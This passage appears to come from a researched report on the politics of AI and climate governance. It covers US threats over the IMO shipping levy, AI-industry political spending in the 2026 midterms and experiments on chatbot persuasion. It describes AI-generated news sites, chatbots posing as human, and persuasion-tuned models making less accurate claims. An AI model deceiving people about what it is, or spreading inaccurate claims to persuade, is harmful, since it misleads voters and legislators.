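At the October 2025 session, states considered a proposal to use explicit acceptance for the framework. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, reports that many states supported the proposal but does not name the proposer. The change would have suited the United States, which objected to an international body imposing charges without each country's consent. It would also have made pressure easier to apply, because an opponent would only have had to persuade governments to do nothing and could have had years to do it.

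BIMCO explains that the framework's text assumed tacit acceptance and set fixed dates, starting just after the 16-month wait. Under explicit acceptance, some requirements might have come into force after their intended start dates. The IMO has used tacit acceptance to amend MARPOL for about 50 years, usually for uncontroversial adjustments. A new charge on fuel is a much bigger change, so it was reasonable to ask for explicit acceptance, though doing so also suited those who asked.

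### Six months of warnings

The United States walked out of the committee's talks in April 2025 and warned of "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the framework. The committee approved the text anyway, by 63 votes to 16 with 24 abstentions. The supporters included the EU countries, China, Japan, Brazil and India, according to National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (2025). Saudi Arabia led the opponents, most of them oil producers.

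That August, four members of the American cabinet issued a joint statement. Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, put the other members "on notice" that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate" if they went ahead, but did not list any penalties. A second statement, on 10 October, did. The United States would consider:

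- barring ships registered in certain countries from American ports;
- restricting visas for ships' crews;
- commercial and financial penalties, including some connected with US government contracts;
- extra port fees for ships that supporting countries owned, operated or registered;
- sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies".

The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) also mentions tariffs, but the list in National Law Review does not.

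These threats meet the test for coercion. Their purpose is clear from the October statement, which referred to "imposing costs on countries if they support the NZF". Withdrawing access to American ports to punish a vote is hard to defend on the ground that access is a favour the United States may withdraw. That defence also does not cover sanctions on officials, who would suffer personally for representing their governments. Unlike Macedonia's exclusion from NATO, these penalties did not follow from an existing policy. Port fees and crew visas were unrelated to ships' emissions until the United States linked them.

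American officials also applied pressure in private, contacting national capitals and individuals directly, according to Seas At Risk, an environmental campaign group. The group does not name any delegate who received a specific threat, so the published statements are the better evidence. President Trump declared on social media that the United States would not stand for a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

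### The vote to adjourn

The members met in London on 14 October 2025 to adopt the framework. BIMCO says the members were close to voting on explicit acceptance when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, but Seas At Risk says Brazil had just requested a vote on the framework itself. Both accounts say the members had to vote on the adjournment first, because the IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one.

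IMO member states voted 57 to 49 on 17 October to postpone the decision for a year, according to *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, a notice from the ship classification company DNV. The delay also held up unrelated amendments, including tighter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic.

The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, three more than the 54 it needed. If four of its supporters had voted against it, the result would have been a tie. The motion should then have failed for lack of a majority, although IMO's explanation of its voting rules doesn't mention ties. Five switches would clearly have defeated it. Seas At Risk puts much of the blame on Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, which abstained. But if both had voted against the motion, it would still have passed by 57 to 51.

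If the same 106 states had voted on adopting the framework, it would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than were cast to continue. This is a rough estimate, because some of the 106 may not have been parties to Annex VI, and only parties could vote on adoption.

Opponents needed only 36 of 106 votes to defeat the framework outright, but 57 countries voted to adjourn. Presumably many of the 57 were not prepared to vote no, since otherwise the adjournment would have been unnecessary. A government that had supported the framework in April could vote to postpone it without reversing its own policy or provoking Washington, which had threatened countries that voted in favour. Some supporters may also have preferred a delay to a recorded defeat.

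The case is mixed on the procedure test. The motion prevented the decision the session had met to make, apparently just after someone had asked for it. However, the stated purpose of the delay was to seek consensus, and IMO (2025) announced that the session would reconvene in twelve months. A majority also chose the delay in a roll-call vote, which made governments answerable for the postponement but not for their view of the framework.

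### The American case

Rubio and colleagues called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They also said it required expensive fuels that were not available at global scale, favoured China, and penalised liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American industry leads.

The Cato Institute makes the argument about consent more carefully. The United States cannot veto an amendment. It could exempt ships under its own flag by formally objecting, but more than 99 per cent of its international trade travels on foreign-flagged ships, which would pay the fees and pass them on. No legislature would have to vote on the charge. The fund might take in $10 billion to $15 billion a year, compared with the IMO's regular budget of $58.5 million in 2026.

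IMO denies that the scheme is a global carbon tax, because the fees depend on each ship's performance and the money goes back into shipping rather than to governments. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but companies still have to pay. A better reply is that countries already charge foreign ships without asking the ships' customers. The EU has its own emissions charges for shipping, and the United States was threatening port fees. The parties to MARPOL also accepted its amendment procedure when they joined, but that procedure is used mainly for technical rules, so accepting it is weak consent to a fund worth billions.

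The cost to consumers looks modest. Zaritsky and Patrick estimate it at about $15 per American a year by 2030, partly because imports are a small share of the US economy. Cato cites modelling that shipping costs per ton-mile could rise by 16 to 47 per cent by 2030, which is compatible with the $15 estimate because freight is a small part of the price of most goods. Americans would get little back, since few American shipowners or clean-fuel producers would qualify for the rewards.

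Parts of the August statement exaggerated what the framework would do. It said "even small vessels" would face millions of dollars in fees, but the framework exempts ships below 5,000 gross tonnage. It also said the standards would "preclude" natural gas and biofuels, but a ship could burn any fuel and pay for the shortfall. Nothing shows that the signatories knew these claims were wrong. The statement's use of the word "tax" is defensible as opinion.

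### From one delay to the next

*Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the State Department was drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against the framework. The committee met again in late April, and almost 100 delegations spoke. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) quotes Thomas Kazakos of the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body, saying that many states still could not adopt the rules without further changes. The members agreed to hold two rounds of talks and tentatively set 4 December for resuming the adjourned session.

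The first round, in September, produced several alternatives. Liberia wanted the requirements to depend on whether cleaner fuels were available and affordable. Japan, which had supported the framework in April 2025, suggested that shipowners direct their own contributions instead of paying the set fees. Other delegations firmly rejected this idea. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system of pricing and collection.

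By November the American delegation was open to a 2029 start if the deal had no global carbon tax and no IMO-run fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), which relied on informal reports from the talks. The delegation added that it could still use the penalties announced in October 2025, though it did not want to. Tunagur and Saul's *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* reports that Washington proposed a voluntary reward scheme, while EU members and some Pacific islands still wanted a compulsory levy.

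The second round ended on 27 November without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reported a count by a University College London research group in which most of the states that spoke still backed the April 2025 design. The committee began its 85th session three days later, and the IMO extended it to include 4 December, the day reserved for the vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) concluded that adoption could no longer happen before 2027.

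IMO secretary-general Arsenio Dominguez said any substantive change to the text would have to circulate for six months before adoption. He also wanted to avoid another divisive vote, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Vanuatu's representative accused an "oil mafia" of obstructing the talks, according to Blueconomy's *Decarbonizzazione dello shipping, Vanuatu accusa la «mafia del petrolio»*.

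Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that on 3 December the committee was preparing to continue negotiations in 2027 under a revised proposal, which would reopen the emissions targets and alter the two-tier structure. The rules would probably take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. The closing plenary on 4 December still had to approve this outcome and decide whether to reconvene the adjourned session. The original framework had not been voted down, but Schuler thought it increasingly unlikely to be adopted in that form.

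### How much the threats explain

Much of the opposition had causes other than American threats. Such threats are very unlikely to explain why Iran, Russia and Venezuela voted no in April 2025. Gulf states and Russia said they feared economic harm, and oil exporters had an interest in slowing the move to other fuels. Several governments had doubted whether a pollution treaty should include a charge, although the IMO's legal division advised that it could.

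Shipowners had practical doubts too. Sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore in October 2026, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel, according to Cyprus Mail. PortNews' *Nine shipping groups seek IMO deal in London* (2026) reports that nine industry associations wanted one global rule but conceded that most existing ships had no commercially viable clean fuel. According to Shakil and Baertlein's *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (2025), some of the largest oil tanker companies had "grave concerns" in 2025, while big container lines generally favoured global rules.

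The October statement threatened every country that might vote yes, so there is no unthreatened group of possible supporters to compare them with. Greece and Cyprus could have abstained out of fear, because of their shipowners' objections, or both. The best available comparison is with the April vote, which came after the first vague warning and before the detailed list. Support was already shaky then. The 63 votes in favour would have been enough for a two-thirds majority, but the framework would have failed if 16 of the 24 abstainers had voted no.

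Only 49 delegations voted to continue in October, so at least 14 of April's 63 supporters did not. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* notes that support weakened amid the American threats. Some of these states may have wanted more time to negotiate. But changing four or five votes would have been enough to decide the adjournment, and it would be surprising if the threats changed fewer than that. As in Colombia, the margin was small enough that other causes could also have been decisive.

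The threats explain less of what happened in 2026, when governments disagreed about natural gas, the fund and the pace of cuts, which they would have had to settle anyway. Support in a working group also does not translate directly into votes. If the observers were right that two-thirds wanted central pricing, governments may have been reluctant to vote on it out of fear, or they may equally have been following the IMO's habit of deciding by consensus. The threat of penalties remained throughout, so nobody can say how the talks would have gone without it.

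### The price of a single vote

Threats of this kind can work even on countries that would accept the penalty to get the agreement. In an invented example, a small country values an agreement at 100 and would lose 10 to the threatened penalty if it voted yes. If its vote has a one in 20 chance of deciding the result, voting yes gains it 5 on average and loses it 10, so it abstains. If every supporter makes the same calculation, the agreement fails, even though each would have preferred the agreement with the penalty to no agreement, and the country making the threat never has to punish anyone. Punishing sixty countries at once would be expensive, but that protects them only if they can rely on one another to vote yes.

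The same calculation would apply to an AI agreement that many countries adopted by open vote. A few countries control the design and manufacture of advanced chips, the largest cloud services and the most valuable software markets. One of them could threaten to refuse export licences or cut off computing services. Losing its supply of advanced chips could hurt a country more than port fees, which make trade more expensive, because finding another supplier may take years.

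A threat to refuse chip exports would be easier to hide than the one at the IMO. Governments already restrict these exports on security grounds, so a refusal after a vote could look like a routine licensing decision. A diplomat could mention the licence and the vote in the same conversation but never connect them in writing. Without something like the October statement, outsiders would struggle to show that the threat failed the coercion test.

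The United States, which has rejected global governance of AI, might also have less reason to threaten other states over an AI treaty. It could not escape the shipping charge by staying out, because other countries' ships carry its trade, but it could avoid many AI treaties by not joining, since its main laboratories are at home. That would change if members agreed to keep uninspected AI systems out of their markets, because American companies would then face the rules abroad whether or not Washington had consented, much as American importers would have paid the shipping charge.

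An AI agreement would probably need frequent technical amendments too, because a limit on computing power can become outdated quickly. Tacit acceptance would let the parties update the limit without waiting for dozens of parliaments. But a government that watched the IMO dispute may hesitate to accept a procedure that could later introduce a charge or a new power, and it may demand explicit acceptance for every amendment.

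## The campaigns over AI regulation in the United States

The American fights over AI regulation have concerned domestic law, not treaties. They are still relevant to ratification because an AI treaty would go before the same senators, and the same donors would probably support or oppose it with similar arguments. In the 2026 congressional elections, two rival political networks with money from the AI industry together spent at least $117 million. Most of that spending was lawful and under the committees' own names, but journalists also found campaigns that hid who was speaking or paying.

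### The claim about jail in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, was among the critics who warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others misused their software. The bill did contain a criminal penalty at that point, because developers had to certify their compliance to a state agency under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model did not risk prosecution.

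The critics cited a real clause but misdescribed what would trigger it, much as the home-schooling groups had done with the disability convention. There is no evidence that they knew they were wrong. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August, before the final votes, so it can't explain the veto. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

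### Two networks and their aims

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, and Fortune (2025) quotes its promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. In its announcement, Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework". Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has run advertisements for a single national standard in place of separate state rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

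Public First Action, the main group on the other side, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI and opposes federal laws that would stop states from regulating it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the group at least $40 million.

The main donors to Leading the Future are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, who together gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. The total usually quoted for the network is $125 million, which is $50 million more than these donors gave. That total comes from the group's own accounting, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), from the newsletter HR News.

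The network's spending is also easy to miscount, because Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each transfer counts as a payment before any of it is spent on advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found from federal filings that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election, but $40 million of that had gone to those two committees. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the network's actual spending in mid-October at $28.4 million.

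Public First Action is a nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But Anthropic's money can still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing other donors' money for elections.

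### Advertisements that never mention AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

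Gober's advertisement came closest to the subject. It referred to "promoting American technology investment", according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

This is cynical but passes the deception test, because the committees ran the advertisements under their own registered names, and a group may praise a candidate for something other than its reason for choosing him. But voters learn very little from those names. Someone who sees "Jobs and Democracy PAC" at the end of a video has to trace its funding through federal filings to reach Public First Action, and no disclosure is required beyond that point.

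### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of the network's donors.

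Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that committees favouring stricter rules spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, including over $13 million from the Public First network. A later count puts Public First's share at $15 million. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman. In the primary on 23 June 2026, Lasher led Bores by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the votes counted.

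The result cannot be credited simply to the $8 million. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted early on that the attack was helping to raise Bores's profile. The money spent in his favour, much of which came late, could also explain the rise, and nobody has separated the two effects.

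The attack was meant partly as a warning to other politicians, and it followed a model from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding the subject of AI regulation. But threatening to pay for a rival's campaign does not meet the coercion test, even when a few rich people supply the money.

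The warning also caused problems for the people who issued it. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Another large donor, Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

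### The November results

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Bores primary | More than $8 million against him | $13–15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent looks much better than Public First's 59 per cent, but it gave largely to candidates who were expected to win. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

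Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. Its best-known losing candidate was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that American Mission and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her. Republicans backed by Leading the Future in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

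The simplest explanation for much of this is that Democrats had a very good year. Graham would have been in trouble even if AI had not been an issue, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that the Republicans Public First backed also did worse than the Democrats it backed. Because the national swing was so large, the November results are a poor test of either network's message.

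Still, it was unusually hard to buy a result on AI. Few people own cryptocurrency or have strong views about how to regulate it, so Fairshake faced little resistance. Voters already had opinions about AI and about the data centres being built near their homes, and forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. The pro-regulation committees could also afford to respond, unlike Fairshake's targets. But money alone did not win for that side either, since Bores lost with more than twice as much AI money spent for him as against him.

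Financial support also did not guarantee that a politician would side with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. It also gave $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### A news site without reporters

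In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI rules, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of the news site The Wire by Acutus. Johnston, who works for the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* finding no such journalist.

The site had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. An AI detector classed 69 per cent of them as wholly machine-written and another 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors can be wrong. The site's code, which contained a button for generating a story draft and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", was better evidence. A Harvard professor had apparently answered that interviewer's questions believing he was helping independent journalists.

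Johnston's evidence about who paid was weaker. It linked the site to Novus, a Republican public relations firm, and Novus to one of its listed clients, the consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called this "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future then replied that it had not known about the site and that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", as quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The group said it had dropped the vendor. It thereby conceded a connection to the site, which was more than Johnston had been able to prove.

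The site fails the deception test whoever paid for it, because it presented automated advocacy as independent reporting. It probably persuaded few people, since only about 15 per cent of its articles concerned AI and Johnston found four links to it on Twitter. It stopped publishing after the story appeared, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### Warnings about China, for $5,000 a video

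In May 2026, WIRED first reported that Build American AI was funding a campaign by social media influencers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of it because a marketer offered her money to take part. A first round of posts praised American innovation. For the second, agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, with a suggested script about China obtaining data about the speaker's children.

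The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the report, describes a 1 April post by an influencer with 1.4 million followers. WIRED had found it labelled as an advertisement with no sponsor named. By the time The Insider looked, someone had added a line crediting Build American AI. The original label showed that the post was paid for but concealed who paid, which is enough to fail the deception test, even though many people sincerely hold the view she was paid to express.

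OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding the groups behind the campaign. Critics have tended to ignore the distinction between a company and its executives. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) names both companies as funders in its title, but the known money came from people connected with them. OpenAI is still closer to the super PAC Leading the Future than its denials suggest, because its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, helped set it up. He says he has no part in running it now.

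In November, a larger investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles on AI, mostly without disclosing it. The posts shared tracking links that led back to a marketing agency, Urban Legend, which declined to comment. One post named Build American AI, but the group may not have been behind the others. Some of the campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", and others promoted selling American chips to China, which is almost the opposite of what the TikTok scripts recommended.

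### The account that posed as an opponent

The most serious allegation concerns two accounts on X that argued with each other. *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* (Lorenz and Johnston, June 2026) linked both to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn the public. One of that second account's posts showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

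Some of the evidence is about timing. The first account appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and the two accounts started posting about AI on the same day. That is suspicious, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts. Johnston also had a personal stake, because he had written earlier that the same political operation was attacking him through an anonymous account.

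If the allegation is true, this deception is much worse than a paid influencer hiding a sponsor, because real activists have to answer for the fake activist's violent words, and legislators who hear from them may trust them less. The 2016 video of supposed Ukrainian fighters threatening Dutch voters worked in the same way. The public evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation, but it does not settle the matter.

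### Accusations against the other side

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. The post received more than 170 million views. The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a public relations firm, DEY., had been working with him. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI.

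Asked on Fox News on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon said "Not at all". Pirate Wires had an email from the same day in which the firm tried to book an interview for him, and two anonymous sources who said that it was working with him. The conservative outlet RedState's summary, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), treats this as proof that he lied. He told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation on promotion before he posted, which the email does not contradict. His broader answer on television was false if he already knew the firm was acting for him. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires. Coxon signed the warning with his own name, so readers knew whose opinion it was.

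There is foreign activity too. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for American electricity prices. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that some of the posts linked to genuine news stories and that most got little or no response. The accounts still fail the deception test because they posed as Americans. OpenAI has an obvious interest in suggesting that hostility to data centres is foreign, but its own finding that the posts had negligible reach is evidence against this.

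Some of what both networks are criticized for is only spin. Build American AI boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters after spending at least $500,000 on advertisements to collect their details, or about a dollar each, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Those people did sign up. The same article notes that Public First Action described itself as fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

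None of this fails the procedure test, since both networks were trying to choose the people who would decide, and the elections took place.

### What the polls asked

Support for AI rules is broad. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In the NBC exit poll for the 2026 election, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

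How much voters care about AI is less clear. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Days before the election, HR News said polls showed that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. Both can be right, because people tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it, and answers to a question that includes data centres also reflect anger about electricity bills.

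These questions were about domestic rules, so the 80 per cent in Gallup's poll can't be read as 80 per cent support for a treaty. A treaty would ask voters to accept foreign inspectors or a shared limit, and to trust China to comply. Some people who support domestic rules would object to that. Others, who worry that domestic rules would only help China, might find a treaty easier to accept than a law that bound only American companies.

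Some Republican strategists concluded from the election that talk of beating China had not moved voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that it "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". But candidates were using that message to defend data centres and light regulation, and it might work better against an agreement with China, where cheating would be the main question.

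### From 60 votes to 67

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That is the number needed to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill, while 34 can block a treaty.

This makes the industry's contributions to candidates in safe seats look less wasteful. They do little to change who controls Congress, but they may buy access to people who will be there for years, and NDTV Profit points out that access is most useful for blocking or diluting a measure. A senator from a safe state has more to fear from a primary than from a general election, and the two networks concentrated their spending on primaries. Senators also serve six-year terms, so about two-thirds of them were not up for election in November 2026.

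The treaty's supporters now have donors who can match the industry's spending in a primary, an advantage that neither Wilson's allies in 1919 nor the disability groups in 2012 had on this scale. But they would need to win over senators from both parties, and Public First's record with Republican candidates was poor.

A treaty could also divide the two coalitions differently. Many people who want strict AI rules have spent two years defending the right of states to write them, and a treaty can override state law. The Senate might reassure them with conditions like those attached to the disability convention. Leading the Future says it wants one national standard, and some of its donors might accept an international one that also bound Chinese companies. Leading the Future's opposition to anything that helps China gain the lead would be harder to overcome, particularly under an administration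 that rejects global governance of AI.

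## Experiments on AI persuasion and automated messages to legislators

Opponents of an AI treaty could use AI to argue with voters, or to write to senators in the name of constituents who do not exist. Researchers have tested both methods. Chatbots change the opinions of paid volunteers more than skilled human persuaders do, but most of the change fades within months, and few voters seem to want to discuss politics with a chatbot. Fake letters do not depend on voters' interest, because they go to legislators' offices, which read their mail anyway.

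### Chatbots against champion debaters

The toughest test of AI persuasion so far ran in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They measured every effect against a control group that discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot.

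The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them. Many then had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they lost again.

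| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The humans were at a slight disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared answers, as a real campaigner could.

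The AI was also better at raising money. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the questions on policy, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If a country takes two years to ratify a treaty, most of a chatbot's effect from the first year would probably be gone by the vote.

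### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models followed different instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Those told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive.

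Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which eases the worry that AI could exploit each voter's particular weaknesses. But the researchers also trained a small, freely available model to persuade about as well as a leading commercial one, so safeguards at the big AI companies would not stop everyone.

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims the models had made and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

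The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use invented facts. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

This complicates the deception test, because a campaign could set a chatbot to argue against a treaty and spread thousands of false statements about its text without anyone deciding to lie. At first this would be misinformation. If the campaign learned how often the chatbot was wrong and kept it running, ignorance would become a poor defence.

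### Getting people to act

Legislators care less about people's opinions than about how people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider using their own names and e-mail addresses to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

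The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions may therefore miss much of what AI could do in politics, which is to get people to act on views they already hold. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants had agreed to the conversation for money.

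### Voters who are not paid to listen

Real voters have to notice a message before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 participants, chatbots were roughly as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, chatbots and videos each raised support for a policy on college fees for immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

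Some of the chatbots in that experiment claimed to be human and others said they were AI, but this made no difference to the result. A campaign that uses a human name to hide that its chatbot is AI fails the deception test and, given this result, may gain nothing from it.

Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people outside the survey. They showed 8,253 social media users an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, and 73 of them (one in 113) typed at least two messages. Commercial or political sponsors might recruit a smaller share than a university.

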